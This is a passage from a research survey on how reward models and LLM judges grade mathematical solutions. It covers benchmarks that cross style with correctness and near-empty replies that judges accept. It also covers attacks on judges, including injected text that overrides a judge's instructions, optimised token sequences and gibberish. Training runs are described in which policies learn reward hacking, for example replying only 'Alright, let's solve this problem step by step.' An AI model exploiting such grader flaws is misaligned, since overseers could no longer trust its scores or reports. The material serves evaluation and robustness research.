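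Under any scoring rule, it is odd that Qwen's scores fell by 0.85 when the numbers in the question changed but by only 0.32 when the whole question did, because an unrelated question is the worse mismatch. Xu and colleagues saw the same order in the smaller Skywork model. A plausible explanation is that these graders compare a solution with its question only where the two overlap. In one of Tiwari and colleagues' examples, the solution has a man walking 3 miles to work, which contradicts a question in which he lives 8 miles away but contradicts nothing in a question about the length of a red rope. This explanation would support a narrower version of Xu and colleagues' claim, namely that graders penalise contradiction more readily than irrelevance. If the prose is right about Qwen, its gap is even wider than the table suggests, and if the prose is right about the larger Skywork model, that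 model is an exception.

### Crossing style with correctness

Rewording a solution shows whether style matters when the reasoning stays fixed, but not whether a better-presented wrong answer can beat a plain right one. *RM-Bench* tests this by comparing right and wrong responses across nine pairings of three styles. It has 1,327 items, of which 529 are mathematics and 228 are code. For each mathematics problem, GPT-4o wrote several solutions, and *RM-Bench* uses one that reached the known answer and one that didn't, so the right and wrong responses come from the same model. Earlier test sets often took good responses from a strong model and bad ones from a weak model, so a grader could succeed by recognising the strong model's style. In mathematics, the short versions average about 320 tokens and the fully formatted ones 720.

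The first two rows below come from *RM-Bench* itself and the last two from a comparison in *Patterning in Practice*.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct (2024) | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% |

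The first of these had the best average score in 2024. When the wrong response had the fancier style, its accuracy was slightly below chance, and on hard mathematics pairs it was only 28.4%, which means it usually preferred the wrong solution rather than just missing the errors. SOLAR showed the opposite bias, doing better when the right response was the plainer one.

The newer Skywork models do much better on hard pairs, and the additive model with $s$ points for soundness and $f$ for polish may roughly explain why. Suppose the log-odds of a correct choice are $s + f$ on easy pairs and $s - f$ on hard ones. For the 2024 model, accuracies of 89.0% and 46.6% correspond to log-odds of 2.09 and −0.14, so $s \approx 0.98$ and $f \approx 1.11$. For the newer 8-billion-parameter model, the log-odds are 2.43 and 0.85, so $s \approx 1.64$ and $f \approx 0.79$. These values predict accuracies of 73%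 and 84% on normal pairs, close to the actual 74.7% and 85.7%. On this reading, the weight on correctness rose by two thirds while the weight on style fell by less than a third, so most of the progress on hard pairs came from better detection of errors. The newer model would still reward polish in a solution whose soundness it couldn't assess. These figures are approximate because the calculation pools four subjects.

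Other recent graders score higher still. *Skill-RM* (2026) lists Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B at 92.8%, averaged over the easy, normal and hard scores, so the model must get at least 78.4% of the hard pairs right even if it is perfect on the rest. The best model of 2024 dropped by 28.1 points in accuracy from normal to hard pairs, while *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports a drop of 8.8 points for its judge, JEV (95% interval 7.1 to 10.6).

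An average score for resistance to style can mislead about reasoning, though, because it includes safety questions, where the wrong response may refuse a harmless request or comply with a harmful one. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, break the scores down by subject for several small judges that write out an assessment before choosing. Their own 8-billion-parameter judge scored 93.9% on safety, 73.4% on mathematics and 64.2% on code. Another judge of the same size, JudgeLRM, scored 86.4% on mathematics but only 54.2% on chat.

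### Errors that occurred naturally

JudgeBench controls style more simply. According to *FastGuide* (2026), each pair consists of two responses by the same model to the same question in general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics or coding, one objectively correct and one plausible but wrong. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) counts 350 pairs written by GPT-4o and 270 by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The responses aren't edited, so a faulty edit can't spoil them. However, JudgeBench doesn't vary style on purpose. It tests whether a grader can find errors when presentation offers little help, so a low score doesn't show that presentation misled the grader.

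A high score on *RM-Bench* doesn't guarantee a high score on JudgeBench. In *Skill-RM*'s comparison, an 8-billion-parameter grader called Rubric-RM scored 80.6% on *RM-Bench* but 44.4% on JudgeBench, which is below chance. *Skill-RM*'s own grader, built on a 27-billion-parameter model, scored 91.5% and 82.1% respectively. *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) separately measured 92.3% and 76.4% for a Skywork-Reward-V2 model, and 72.6% and 61.5% for the general-purpose model Qwen3-32B used as a judge. In the same paper, a rule that picks a response by length alone scored just under 47% on both benchmarks, so no grader can get a high overall score on either by counting words.

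Benchmarks of located errors require more than a choice between two responses. In *ProcessBench*, a grader has to name the first wrong step or declare that there isn't one. An overall impression of quality is little help here, and a grader that passes every solution gets an F1 score of zero. Some graders that are useful for choosing answers do badly on it, including the PRM that Zhang and colleagues trained on sampled labels. *ProcessBench* doesn't vary style either. The obvious next experiment is to restyle its solutions and test whether graders still find the same step. PRM-BiasBench contains the restyled solutions, but Tiwari and colleagues report changes in the overall score, not in graders' ability to locate the error.

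### Edits that should leave the ranking alone

It is often hard to be sure that an edit should leave a score exactly unchanged. Putting ten quotation marks around an answer doesn't alter its meaning, but a marker might reasonably find it ugly. In reWordBench, Wu and colleagues therefore use a weaker test. For most edits, they change both responses in a pair in the same way, so that any ugliness is shared, and check whether the grader still ranks the better one higher. They applied 28 kinds of edit to pairs from RewardBench and tested ten open graders and GPT-4o, all from 2024. The table shows accuracy before and after some of the edits for three of these graders.

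| Edit | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | InternLM2-20B-Reward | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase question and responses (not mathematics or code) | 91% → 75% | 88% → 80% | 85% → 79% |
| Swap the two answer formats (mathematics) | 95% → 73% | 94% → 95% | 79% → 59% |
| Add the comment "bad" to every line of both programs | 93% → 93% | 96% → 94% | 99% → 96% |
| Add "bad" to the right program and "good" to the wrong one | 93% → 22% | 96% → 56% | 99% → 69% |
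| Append the other program after each program's end | 93% → 15% | 96% → 39% | 99% → 45% |

The two rows on comments form a controlled comparison. Comments don't affect what a program does. Writing "bad" on every line of both programs hardly affected these three graders, so the added text itself wasn't the problem. When the comments favoured the wrong program, the Skywork model chose it 78% of the time. GPT-4o did better but still lost 30 points.

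The last row looks similar but tests whether a grader follows how code runs. Every program in the set ends by returning a result, so any code after it never runs. After the edit, both responses contain the same two programs in opposite orders, and choosing correctly depends on knowing that the first return statement ends the function. Choosing wrongly suggests that the grader missed this, but it is little evidence of a preference for polish.

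Graders also differ in which edits lower their scores. Swapping the answer formats lowered GPT-4o's score by 20 points but didn't lower InternLM2-20B-Reward's. Among the seven open graders that output a numerical score, the one that scored highest on the original RewardBench lost first place under 18 of the 28 edits.

Counting reversed rankings misses cases where a grader still prefers the right response but only just. Zang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Auditor*, measure the grader's confidence instead, meaning the Bradley–Terry probability that it assigns to the better response. For each pair they subtract the confidence after an edit from the confidence before it. The effect size is the mean of these differences divided by their standard deviation:

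$$\hat e = \frac{\overline{\Delta M}}{\mathrm{sd}(\Delta M)}.$$

To test whether the effect could be chance, the analysis flips the signs of the differences at random many times and counts how often the result is at least as extreme as the real one. With 26 reward models and ten edits, there are 260 tests on each subject, and about 13 would look significant at the 5% level by chance alone, so the analysis also corrects for multiple testing.

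On the chat questions from *RM-Bench*, 22 of the 26 models lost confidence significantly after at least one edit. Translating the responses affected all 22, replacing words with synonyms affected 20, and making the responses longer affected only four. The effect size here is the average drop in confidence divided by the standard deviation of the drops, so an average drop of 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.05 gives an effect size of 0.4. An effect size of 0.4 therefore doesn't necessarily mean that accuracy fell noticeably.

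The effects were much smaller in mathematics and code. (A bold heading in the paper states the opposite, but the text beneath it and the plots both show that the objective subjects are the stable ones.) Zang and colleagues take this as a sign that graders are more robust where answers are clearly right or wrong. Another possibility is that graders can barely tell right from wrong in these subjects, and so have little confidence to lose when the wording changes. In the 2024 results from *RM-Bench*, the leading model averaged 60.6% on mathematics and 54.5% on code, where guessing gives 50%.

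### Checking the edits

All of these results depend on each edit changing the intended feature and nothing else, and language models make most of the edits. Suppose a model rephrases "take 25% off, then add 10% tax to the reduced price" and drops the word "reduced". The new version is vaguer and perhaps wrong, so a grader is right to mark it down, but the experiment counts the lower score as sensitivity to style.

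A few such accidents are enough to produce a small effect. One in 40 of Razin and colleagues' paraphrases failed their manual check. If rephrasing spoils good solutions at that rate, and an ideal grader takes 0.8 off the score of each spoiled one, the average change is −0.02. This is as large as the whole rephrasing effect that Tiwari and colleagues found for Skywork, so their style results are compatible with no style bias in either model.

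Faulty edits can also distort the results. A language model asked to polish a flawed solution may correct the flaw as well, so a deserved increase in score looks like a reward for polish. If it is asked to insert an error, it may insert something harmless. For example, the assumption that $a$ and $b$ are greater than 20 is unjustified, but it doesn't affect the rest of the argument if no later step uses it. A grader that gives the same score after such an edit appears to have missed a serious error when the error is minor. Harmless insertions probably don't fully explain why Skywork's score dropped by only 0.15. If a real error lowered the score by 0.9, about five in six insertions would have to be harmless to produce a drop that small.

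Tiwari and colleagues validated their edits in two stages. GPT-4o, which had also written the edits, checked that a rephrased solution kept its mathematics, or that the intended corruption was present. People then reviewed the pairs whose score had changed by more than 0.5. This procedure treats the two kinds of edit differently. A rephrasing that changes the score a lot gets a human check, and reviewers can discard it if the meaning has changed. A false assumption that does *not* change the score gets no human check, even though it counts against the grader. The automatic check confirms only that the assumption is present, not whether it damages the solution. Reviewing a random sample of each kind of edit, without looking at the scores, would avoid this problem.

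Wu and colleagues used several safeguards to keep their edits from changing a text's meaning. For some automatic edits, such as translating a text into Spanish and back five times, they required a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 between numerical representations of the old and new texts. They also looked through the results by hand. A similarity threshold catches garbled text but can easily miss a lost "not", and they acknowledge that they can't strictly guarantee that their paraphrases are equivalent to the originals. They didn't paraphrase mathematics or code, where a small change of wording can ruin an argument. Instead, they edited those texts by fixed rules, such as moving an answer into a box or adding a comment, so anyone can verify that the reasoning is unchanged. The large effects of these rule-based edits are the most trustworthy evidence of surface judgement in reWordBench, although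 some of the edits, such as writing "good" on every line, produce text rarely found in real solutions.

Zang and colleagues describe their synonym and translation edits as altering the "semantic core" of a response, which makes those results also harder to trust. If they are right, neither edit changes only the form, and some loss of confidence may be deserved. The short versions in *RM-Bench* have a related weakness, since a summary of a wrong solution can leave out the step where it went wrong.

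An experiment also needs a baseline for how much scores vary when nothing changes. The Judge Reliability Harness of Dev and colleagues includes one, because it sends judges exact duplicates as well as edited versions. Dev and colleagues tested four LLM judges on four benchmarks, with about ten items per test, and concluded that changes of layout cause larger drops in reliability than changes of wording. On a set of school essays marked from 1 to 6, however, layout changes made no clear difference compared with the baseline. The judges matched the expected score 37.5% of the time on duplicates, and 35.0%, 52.5% and 40.0% of the time after three kinds of layout change. Layout changes appear harmful only when compared with paraphrasing, after which the judges matched the expected score 60.0% of the time. On a benchmark about misuse of AI, agreement with the expected score was lower after paraphrasing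 (57.5%) than after layout changes (72.5% to 82.5%) or on duplicates (83.3%). With ten items, the standard error for a single judge is up to 16 points, so neither pattern is secure.

Human reviewers accepted every edit to the essays and to two sets of responses about harmful requests, but they changed 14 of the 16 results when a model had to work subtle violations into long transcripts of AI agents at work. The main cause was the editing model's safety training, which made it reluctant to write the misbehaviour that the judges were supposed to catch. Without the reviewers, some judges would have lost marks for missing violations that the transcripts did not contain.

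## Searching for inputs that earn undeserved reward

Editing experiments start from ordinary solutions, so they show how a grader treats text that people and models already write. Training and best-of-N selection demand more of a grader because they favour the highest-scoring responses, however rare. Suppose a grader gives full marks to one particular worthless response, which a policy writes once in every 10,000 attempts. The mistake lowers the grader's measured accuracy by a hundredth of a percentage point, too little for any benchmark to detect. But a modest training run of 300 rounds, with 256 responses each, produces 76,800 responses. The worthless response would appear about eight times, and each time the algorithm would make it more likely.

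A worst-case search deliberately looks for wrong responses that the grader accepts, which *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) calls *silent false positives*. Finding one proves that the grader is flawed, but finding none is much weaker evidence that the grader is sound, because a false positive rate of zero covers only the responses that the search tried. A successful search also doesn't show how often students or models would write such a response unprompted.

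### Near-empty replies

Zhao and colleagues found their example when a training run went wrong. They were training a 7-billion-parameter policy with Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from 2024, as the judge, and the policy stopped answering the questions. On 5,000 fresh questions, 94% of its outputs were just the words "Thought Process:", and the judge accepted about 90% of all outputs.

They then tested ten near-empty replies on a range of judges. Four were a blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon. The other six were openers such as "Thought process:" and "Solution", including "Solution" in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. Each judge had a reference answer, and the general-purpose judges were told to answer NO if a solution was unclear or incomplete, so every YES was a false positive. The questions came from three mathematics datasets, GSM8K (grade school), MATH (high school) and AIME (a hard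 American competition), and two general ones, Multi-subject RLVR and NaturalReasoning. The table gives false positive rates averaged over the ten replies, and the highest rate for any one reply on any dataset.

| Judge | All five datasets | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | NaturalReasoning | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 80.6% | 83.4% | 87.7% | 89.1% | 76.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 87.6% | 78.7% | 54.0% | 62.3% | 90.9% |
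| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 21.5% | 17.5% | 3.6% | 20.2% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 12.8% | 22.1% | 3.9% | 15.2% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 4.7% | 25.6% | 28.2% | 2.6% | 57.7% |
| GPT-o1 | 6.0% | 17.6% | 6.3% | 0.4% | 4.8% | 37.3% |

The same judges look reliable on ordinary answers. Five of the researchers graded 500 answers by hand and settled disagreements by majority vote. Qwen2.5-72B agreed with their grades at a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If half of the answers were correct, Qwen2.5-72B and the researchers would have given the same verdict on 94% of the 500. GPT-4o reached 0.90 and LLaMA3-70B 0.81. The answers came from a model told to show its thinking, so hardly any of them can have been a lone colon, and the agreement test could not have revealed the problem.

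These results don't fit the usual explanation that judges are fooled by polished writing, since a lone colon isn't polished. Looking like a solution does matter to some judges. On AIME, Qwen2.5-72B accepted a blank space 17.9% of the time and "Solution" 90.9%. LLaMA3-70B showed the opposite pattern there, accepting the blank space 95.1% of the time and "Let's solve this problem step by step." 61.0%. Small changes in wording also matter: GPT-4o accepted "Solution:" on 36.6% of GSM8K problems but "The solution" on only 7.6%. All these judges fail at matching, since the replies contain no final answer to compare with the reference.

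The false positive rate did not fall steadily as judges got larger. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters) had the lowest rate, but it agreed with the human markers only slightly more than chance would predict (kappa 0.10). The rate rose sharply at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion.

Making the judge reason step by step had equally uneven effects. It cut Qwen2.5-72B's rate on Multi-subject RLVR from 51.4% to 5.3%, but raised its rate on GSM8K from 87.6% to 95.5%. Qwen2.5-7B's rate on GSM8K rose from 12.8% to 87.6%, while LLaMA3-8B's rate on MATH fell from 85.6% to 42.5%. The step-by-step condition also took a majority vote over five verdicts, so the experiment can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of voting.

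### Whether judges solve the question themselves

Zhao and colleagues suggest that large judges err by solving the problem themselves. Such a judge compares its own answer with the reference, finds that the two agree and outputs YES without using the reply. The researchers sometimes saw Claude 4 do this, and they tested the idea by removing the question from the prompt, which leaves the judge nothing to solve. The table shows the false positive rates for Qwen2.5-72B.

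| Dataset | With the question | Without the question |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 87.6% | 0.0% |
| MATH | 78.7% | 2.8% |
| AIME | 54.0% | 0.0% |
| Multi-subject RLVR | 51.4% | 4.9% |
| NaturalReasoning | 62.3% | 50.1% |

The first four rows fit the hypothesis well. In the last row, half of the near-empty replies still passed although the judge had no question to solve, so there must be another cause as well. The prompt prints the reference answer directly after the reply, so the judge may read "Solution" and the reference together as one complete solution. Reference answers in NaturalReasoning are often long, which could make this mistake more likely, but nobody has tested this.

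The hypothesis also predicts fewer false positives on problems that a judge can't solve. Qwen2.5-72B, GPT-4o and GPT-o1 fit this prediction, since their rates fall as the problems get harder from GSM8K to MATH to AIME, but the rates rise for LLaMA3-70B and Claude 4. A direct test would compare a judge's false positive rate on problems it solves alone with its rate on problems it doesn't. Until someone runs that test, self-solving is a plausible explanation for some judges and a poor one for others.

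If the hypothesis is right, the mistake is comparing the wrong pair of answers, not solving the problem. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) found that solving the problem was the best protection for judges that have no reference answer. A judge accepted 71.9% of wrong answers when the prompt only told it to recompute the answer and compare, but 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer before using the candidate's.

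### Tests on newer judges

Most of the judges in these tables date from 2024 or early 2025. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested seven open judges with 14 kinds of empty or irrelevant reply to 471 mathematics problems. Qwen3.6-35B, a 2026 model, accepted essentially only one of the 14. That is a large improvement on its predecessors, but a judge doesn't have to be new or large to reject such replies. xVerify, a specialised judge with only half a billion parameters, accepted none of the 14 on more than 0.4% of the problems.

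Their results also show that the false positive rate depends heavily on the set-up. With their prompt and problems, Qwen2.5-7B accepted "Thought process:" 86% of the time, whereas Zhao and colleagues had measured 24% for the same model and phrase on MATH. A low rate with one prompt and set of problems therefore doesn't guarantee a low rate with others.

Fixed lists of replies may also understate the problem, since a new judge may reject the published phrases but accept others. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, describes one that searched each judge's own likely outputs for tokens that would trigger false positives. The search pushed false positive rates above 90% in 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. Gupta and Joshi treat these rates as an upper bound. More realistic additions succeeded 27.5% to 58% of the time on judges built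 on Llama, and at most 23% of the time on those built on Qwen and Gemma.

### Attacks on judges that give scores

Judges that mark on a scale, or choose between two answers, can also be manipulated. In *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) built RobustJudge, a test framework with 15 attacks, 8 defences and 13 models. They took deliberately poor answers to eight kinds of task, had people confirm that they were poor, and altered them to win a better verdict. Several of the attacks insert text that imitates an evaluation or tries to override the judge's instructions. A judge that obeys such text is treating the work it is marking as instructions, which is a different weakness from preferring polished answers.

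For judges that give a score out of ten, Li and colleagues subtract any change in the answer's measured quality from the change in its score:

$$\text{effect} = 0.1 \times (\text{change in score}) - (\text{change in quality}).$$

An attack counts as a success if its effect is above zero by any amount, so it succeeds even if the judge's score stays the same and an automatic quality measure drops by 0.01. Attacks can therefore succeed often with a small average effect. Attacks on GPT-5 succeeded 82.8% of the time on average, but their mean effect was 0.118, or about 1.2 points out of ten. GPT-4o had the smallest mean effect of the ten judges compared, although attacks on it succeeded 71.3% of the time. The open model gpt-oss-120B did worse on both measures, with a success rate of 92.1% and a mean effect of 0.256.

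The test with pairs of answers has a stricter criterion, because an attack succeeds only if the judge fails to choose a good reference answer over the altered poor one. The strongest attack succeeded 51% of the time, about the rate expected if the judge chose at random. Averaged over three attacks and four judges, the failure rate was 74.0% for summaries of code and 69.6% for summaries of news, but only 28% to 31% for logic, mathematics and factual knowledge. Li and colleagues suggest that tasks with clear right answers constrain the judge more. That is plausible, but the measure doesn't subtract failures that would have happened without an attack, and a judge may prefer a poor summary to the reference even when the summary hasn't been altered. Failure rates for mathematics also varied widely between judges, from 6.8% for Qwen2.5-7B to 60.0% for Mistral-7B.

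None of the eight defences was best on every measure. Breaking up the text's tokens reduced attack success on translation tasks to 16.8%, but it preserved only 29.7% of the judge's normal behaviour on honest answers. Three defences that added markers or warnings to the prompt preserved more than 92% of normal behaviour but didn't reduce attack success. Li and colleagues also added irrelevant text to one flawed answer and raised its scores from a commercial judging service, but a single answer can't show how common the weakness is.

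### Optimised text and gibberish

An attacker with access to a grader's weights can use its gradients to find small changes to the text that would raise the score. Tiwari and colleagues used this method to search for sequences of up to 100 tokens that would raise a process reward model's scores for eight flawed solutions to AIME 2024 problems. They then added the same sequences to eight flawed solutions to AIME 2025 problems, which the search had not used.

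| PRM | Held-out score before | Held-out score with 100 added tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5B | 0.305 | 0.924 |
| Skywork, 7B | 0.320 | 0.377 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.287 | 0.245 |

Adding the winning sequences to flawed solutions led the smallest PRM to give them near-perfect scores. Tiwari and colleagues report that these sequences consisted mostly of mathematical connectors, such as "Therefore", and formatting tokens. Of these searches, this one comes closest to showing that a grader rewards the look of an argument, because the added words make no argument of their own.

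The results for the two larger PRMs are harder to interpret. Skywork's overall score is the last step's score, so tokens added at the end of a solution could influence it directly. Qwen's is the lowest step score, so tokens placed before the solution had to raise the scores of all the weak steps at once. The comparison therefore mixes differences between the models with differences in the scoring rule. The Qwen search even lowered the score on the eight solutions it was optimising, from 0.658 to 0.437. Tiwari and colleagues conclude that Qwen resists optimisation, but a better search might have succeeded, and their training experiment later raised the same model's score to 1.0.

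In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack a reward model. They scrambled the attacker's output with a fixed substitution of tokens, so the reward model scored nonsense made of repeated fragments, code-like words and several languages. The attacker had no access to the reward model's internals and learned from the score alone which nonsense scored best. The table compares the results with GPT-5's answers to 100 general questions, for two reward models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series.

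| Response | Mean score, Llama-based | Beats GPT-5 | Mean score, Qwen-based | Beats GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 answer | 17.48 | – | 8.12 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1.0% |
| Optimised nonsense, first substitution | 33.64 | 97.6% | 16.86 | 97.9% |
| Optimised nonsense, second substitution | 43.78 | 100% | 14.81 | 92.9% |

The Llama-based model had ranked first on RewardBench 2 and also does well on *RM-Bench*. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a lead of 26 points over the GPT-5 answer implies odds of hundreds of billions to one that a human would prefer the nonsense, when in fact no marker would. Preference data contain almost no text of this kind, so training had not taught the reward model how to score it.

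Random nonsense scored badly, so the reward models don't give high scores to just any strange text. The search had to find particular patterns, and for one of them the length was critical. The responses averaged more than 30 at the full 2,048 tokens, but only about 7 when cut to 1,792 tokens, well below the GPT-5 answers.

This is good evidence that a reward model's scores can be unrelated to quality on inputs far from its training data. It is weak evidence of surface judgement in the ordinary sense, because the nonsense is neither polished nor sound. The experiment also tested chat reward models on general questions, not graders of mathematics. An ordinary policy writes readable text and would be unlikely to produce such sequences by chance, so in practice it matters which of a grader's flaws a policy can find.

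### Training a policy against the grader

Reinforcement learning is itself a search, and it starts from text the policy writes. *Overoptimisation* is the stage of training at which the score keeps rising while the quality it was meant to measure stalls or falls. Tiwari and colleagues cite Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), who found that larger reward models delay overoptimisation but don't prevent it.

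Tiwari and colleagues trained a policy with 1.5 billion parameters on the AIME 2024 problems, using a PRM's score as the only reward. The algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of solutions to each problem and compares each score $r_i$ with the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{sd}(r)}.$$

Solutions with a positive $A_i$ become more likely. The division removes the scale of the scores, so if every solution in a group is wrong and the scores range from 0.10 to 0.12, those small differences change the policy as much as differences between 0.1 and 0.9 would. A policy this small gets almost every AIME problem wrong, so nearly everything it learns comes from differences in the PRM's scores for wrong solutions.

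With the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork PRM, the mean score climbed from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 3% to 4%, or about one correct answer on the 30 problems in a year's AIME. With the Qwen PRM, the score reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had stopped attempting the problems and replied to all of them with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

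The sentence resembles one of the near-empty replies that fooled the LLM judges, but it succeeds for a different reason. An LLM judge that accepts it wrongly marks it as matching the reference answer. The Qwen PRM checks for wrong steps, and the sentence contains none. The PRM's score therefore covers only half of soundness, since it ignores whether the steps answer the question. Using such a score as the whole reward assumes that a reply without errors solves the problem. Checking that the reply contains a final answer would have blocked this collapse.

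### How much of the gain was style

The policy trained with the Skywork PRM did write out solutions, so its higher scores might have come from better reasoning or from wording that the PRM scores highly. To test which, Tiwari and colleagues had the trained policy solve AIME 2025 problems, rephrased its solutions without changing the mathematics, and scored them again.

| Solutions | Mean score |
|---|---|
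| Policy before training | 0.246 |
| Trained policy, rephrased | 0.472 |
| Trained policy | 0.641 |

Training raised the score by $0.641 - 0.246 = 0.395$. Rephrasing removed $0.641 - 0.472 = 0.169$, or 43% of the gain, which the researchers attribute to style. Rephrasing ordinary solutions had lowered the larger Skywork model's scores by only 0.02 on average. Rephrasing can therefore have little effect on the scores of ordinary text but a large effect once a policy has adapted its wording to the grader.

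The 43% is only a rough estimate. Rephrasing may have damaged some solutions, which could be checked by rephrasing the untrained policy's solutions too and measuring how much their scores fall. Training also selected the exact wording that scored highest, so almost any change is likely to lower the score, including changes that no reader would call stylistic. It is therefore safer to attribute the 43% to exact wording than to style.

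Tiwari and colleagues call the other 57% the content component, but they don't show that it reflects better reasoning. Accuracy on the training problems stayed near zero, so the policy had not learned to solve them. It could have learned other habits that survive rephrasing, such as writing more steps, restating the problem, or avoiding claims that the PRM could mark as wrong. These habits would raise the score without making the argument sounder. The policy may also have made fewer mistakes per solution and still reached the wrong answer. Experts would have to mark the steps to decide between these explanations. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) points out that the true reward for an individual output is normally unavailable, so researchers usually infer reward hacking from separate tests of accuracy.

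### How far these training runs represent practice

A small policy on very hard problems is close to the worst case. Zhou shows why with a short calculation. Let $a$ be the policy's accuracy, FPR the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and FNR the share of right answers that it rejects. The judge's pass rate exceeds the true accuracy by

$$(1-a)\,\text{FPR} - a\,\text{FNR} \le 1 - a.$$

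A grader can overstate a policy's accuracy by up to 96 points if the policy is right 4% of the time, but by at most 10 points if it is right 90% of the time.

An undeserved reward also has a larger effect on training when the problem is hard. In a group of eight solutions with a pass-or-fail reward, a single accepted solution gets $A = 2.47$, but if seven are accepted, each gets 0.35. Lyu and colleagues tested the effect with pairs of training runs that differed only in problem difficulty. In 7 of the 12 pairs, the policy exploited the judge on the hard problems but not on the easy ones, and the reverse never happened. The starting policy could solve 17% of the hard problems, so they were considerably easier for it than the AIME was for Tiwari and colleagues' policy.

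Gupta and Joshi also list less extreme cases. In an experiment by Agrawal, a policy trained with a PRM's score as its reward fell from 71% to 31% accuracy on the grade-school problems of GSM8K. Five of ten runs on MATH with an LLM judge collapsed, mostly into empty outputs. So hacking also occurs in policies that could have solved some of the problems.

The bigger difference from practice is that Tiwari and colleagues used a PRM as the only reward. According to Gupta and Joshi, most open reasoning models learn from a program that checks the final answer or runs tests. Such a program also makes mistakes, but it would not reward a sentence with no answer in it. The runs are therefore best read as a test of what behaviour these PRMs would encourage without any other reward or constraint.

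### Which flaws a policy finds

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. Lv reversed the reward on 40% of the questions at random, and a 7-billion-parameter policy still improved from 5% to 72% on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 76% when the rewards were correct. A policy can't learn to trigger random errors. By contrast, when Egashira and colleagues made a checker accept any response containing the word "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker.

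A policy can learn to trigger an error only if it sometimes writes the trigger. Lyu and colleagues express this as *exposure*:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times \text{FPR},$$

where $N$ is the number of responses per training step, $p$ is the share of them that contain the flawed pattern, and FPR is the share of those that the judge accepts. It is the expected number of undeserved rewards per step. Their starting policy produced any of the 14 empty or irrelevant patterns only 19 times in 174,760 responses. With 256 responses per step, that gives at most 0.03 undeserved rewards per step, even for a judge that accepts everything, and in unaltered runs the policy exploited nothing within 300 steps.

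They then fine-tuned the policy to produce the patterns more often. In all 12 main runs in which the policy exploited the judge, it first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. That pattern also had the highest false positive rate in only six of those runs. High accuracy on ordinary answers did not protect a judge from exploitation. A verifier with 97.9% accuracy was exploited in all three of its runs on hard problems, while the model its developers had built it from, with 93.3% accuracy, was exploited in only one. The more accurate verifier accepted far more of the empty replies.

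A judge that accepts the near-empty reply "Solution" 90% of the time is dangerous only if the policy sometimes stops after that word, as the policy of Zhao and colleagues evidently did. Once it does, the reply is easier to reinforce because it works for every question. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) found that reward hacking increases with the share of prompts on which a loophole works, and that the effect disappears when each prompt has its own copy of the model. With a shared model, a reward on one question makes the same trick more likely on all the others.

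Every policy produces ordinary wrong answers, so finding them takes no luck. Zhou trained a 4-billion-parameter model on GSM8K using the model's own verdicts as the reward, without reference answers and with a short answer format that suppressed its reasoning. The judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, while true accuracy stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, the pass rate did not inflate. Judges from other model families also accepted more of the new wrong answers than of the old ones, and a panel that required all three judges to agree still accepted 55% of the new ones.

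Zhou argues that the judges accept these errors because of their content, since the accepted wrong answers became shorter and contained plausible but false arithmetic. The shorter length rules out padding as an explanation, but Zhou also describes the answers as structurally clean, which is a feature of form. Rewording the accepted answers, or giving the same false arithmetic an untidy layout, would help show whether content or form persuaded the judges.

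## What graders' stated reasons and learned preferences show

A grader can reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. For example, a grader that only counts headings will pick the sound solution whenever that solution has more headings. Besides testing graders on edited solutions, researchers have looked for graders' reasons in the explanations that LLM judges write and the patterns in reward models' scores, and some have also examined graders' internal computations.

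### Rationale consistency

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, Alibaba's Qwen team, 2026) measures how many of the human experts' reasons a judge also gives. The data come from HelpSteer3, in which experts compared pairs of chatbot responses and explained their preferences. GPT-5 splits each explanation into single points, keeping specific criticisms and dropping remarks such as "better overall". The resulting test set has 1,000 pairs, each with three to seven points.

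The judge being tested lists five reasons in order of importance and then gives its verdict. Another language model compares the two lists and gives each human point a score from 0 (missing, contradicted or only vaguely expressed) to 1 (fully matched). Each of the judge's reasons can match only one human point, so a single broad complaint can't earn credit for several. If $S_k$ is the highest total that such a matching allows for pair $k$, and the experts made $n_k$ points, then

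$$\text{rationale consistency} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{S_k}{n_k}.$$

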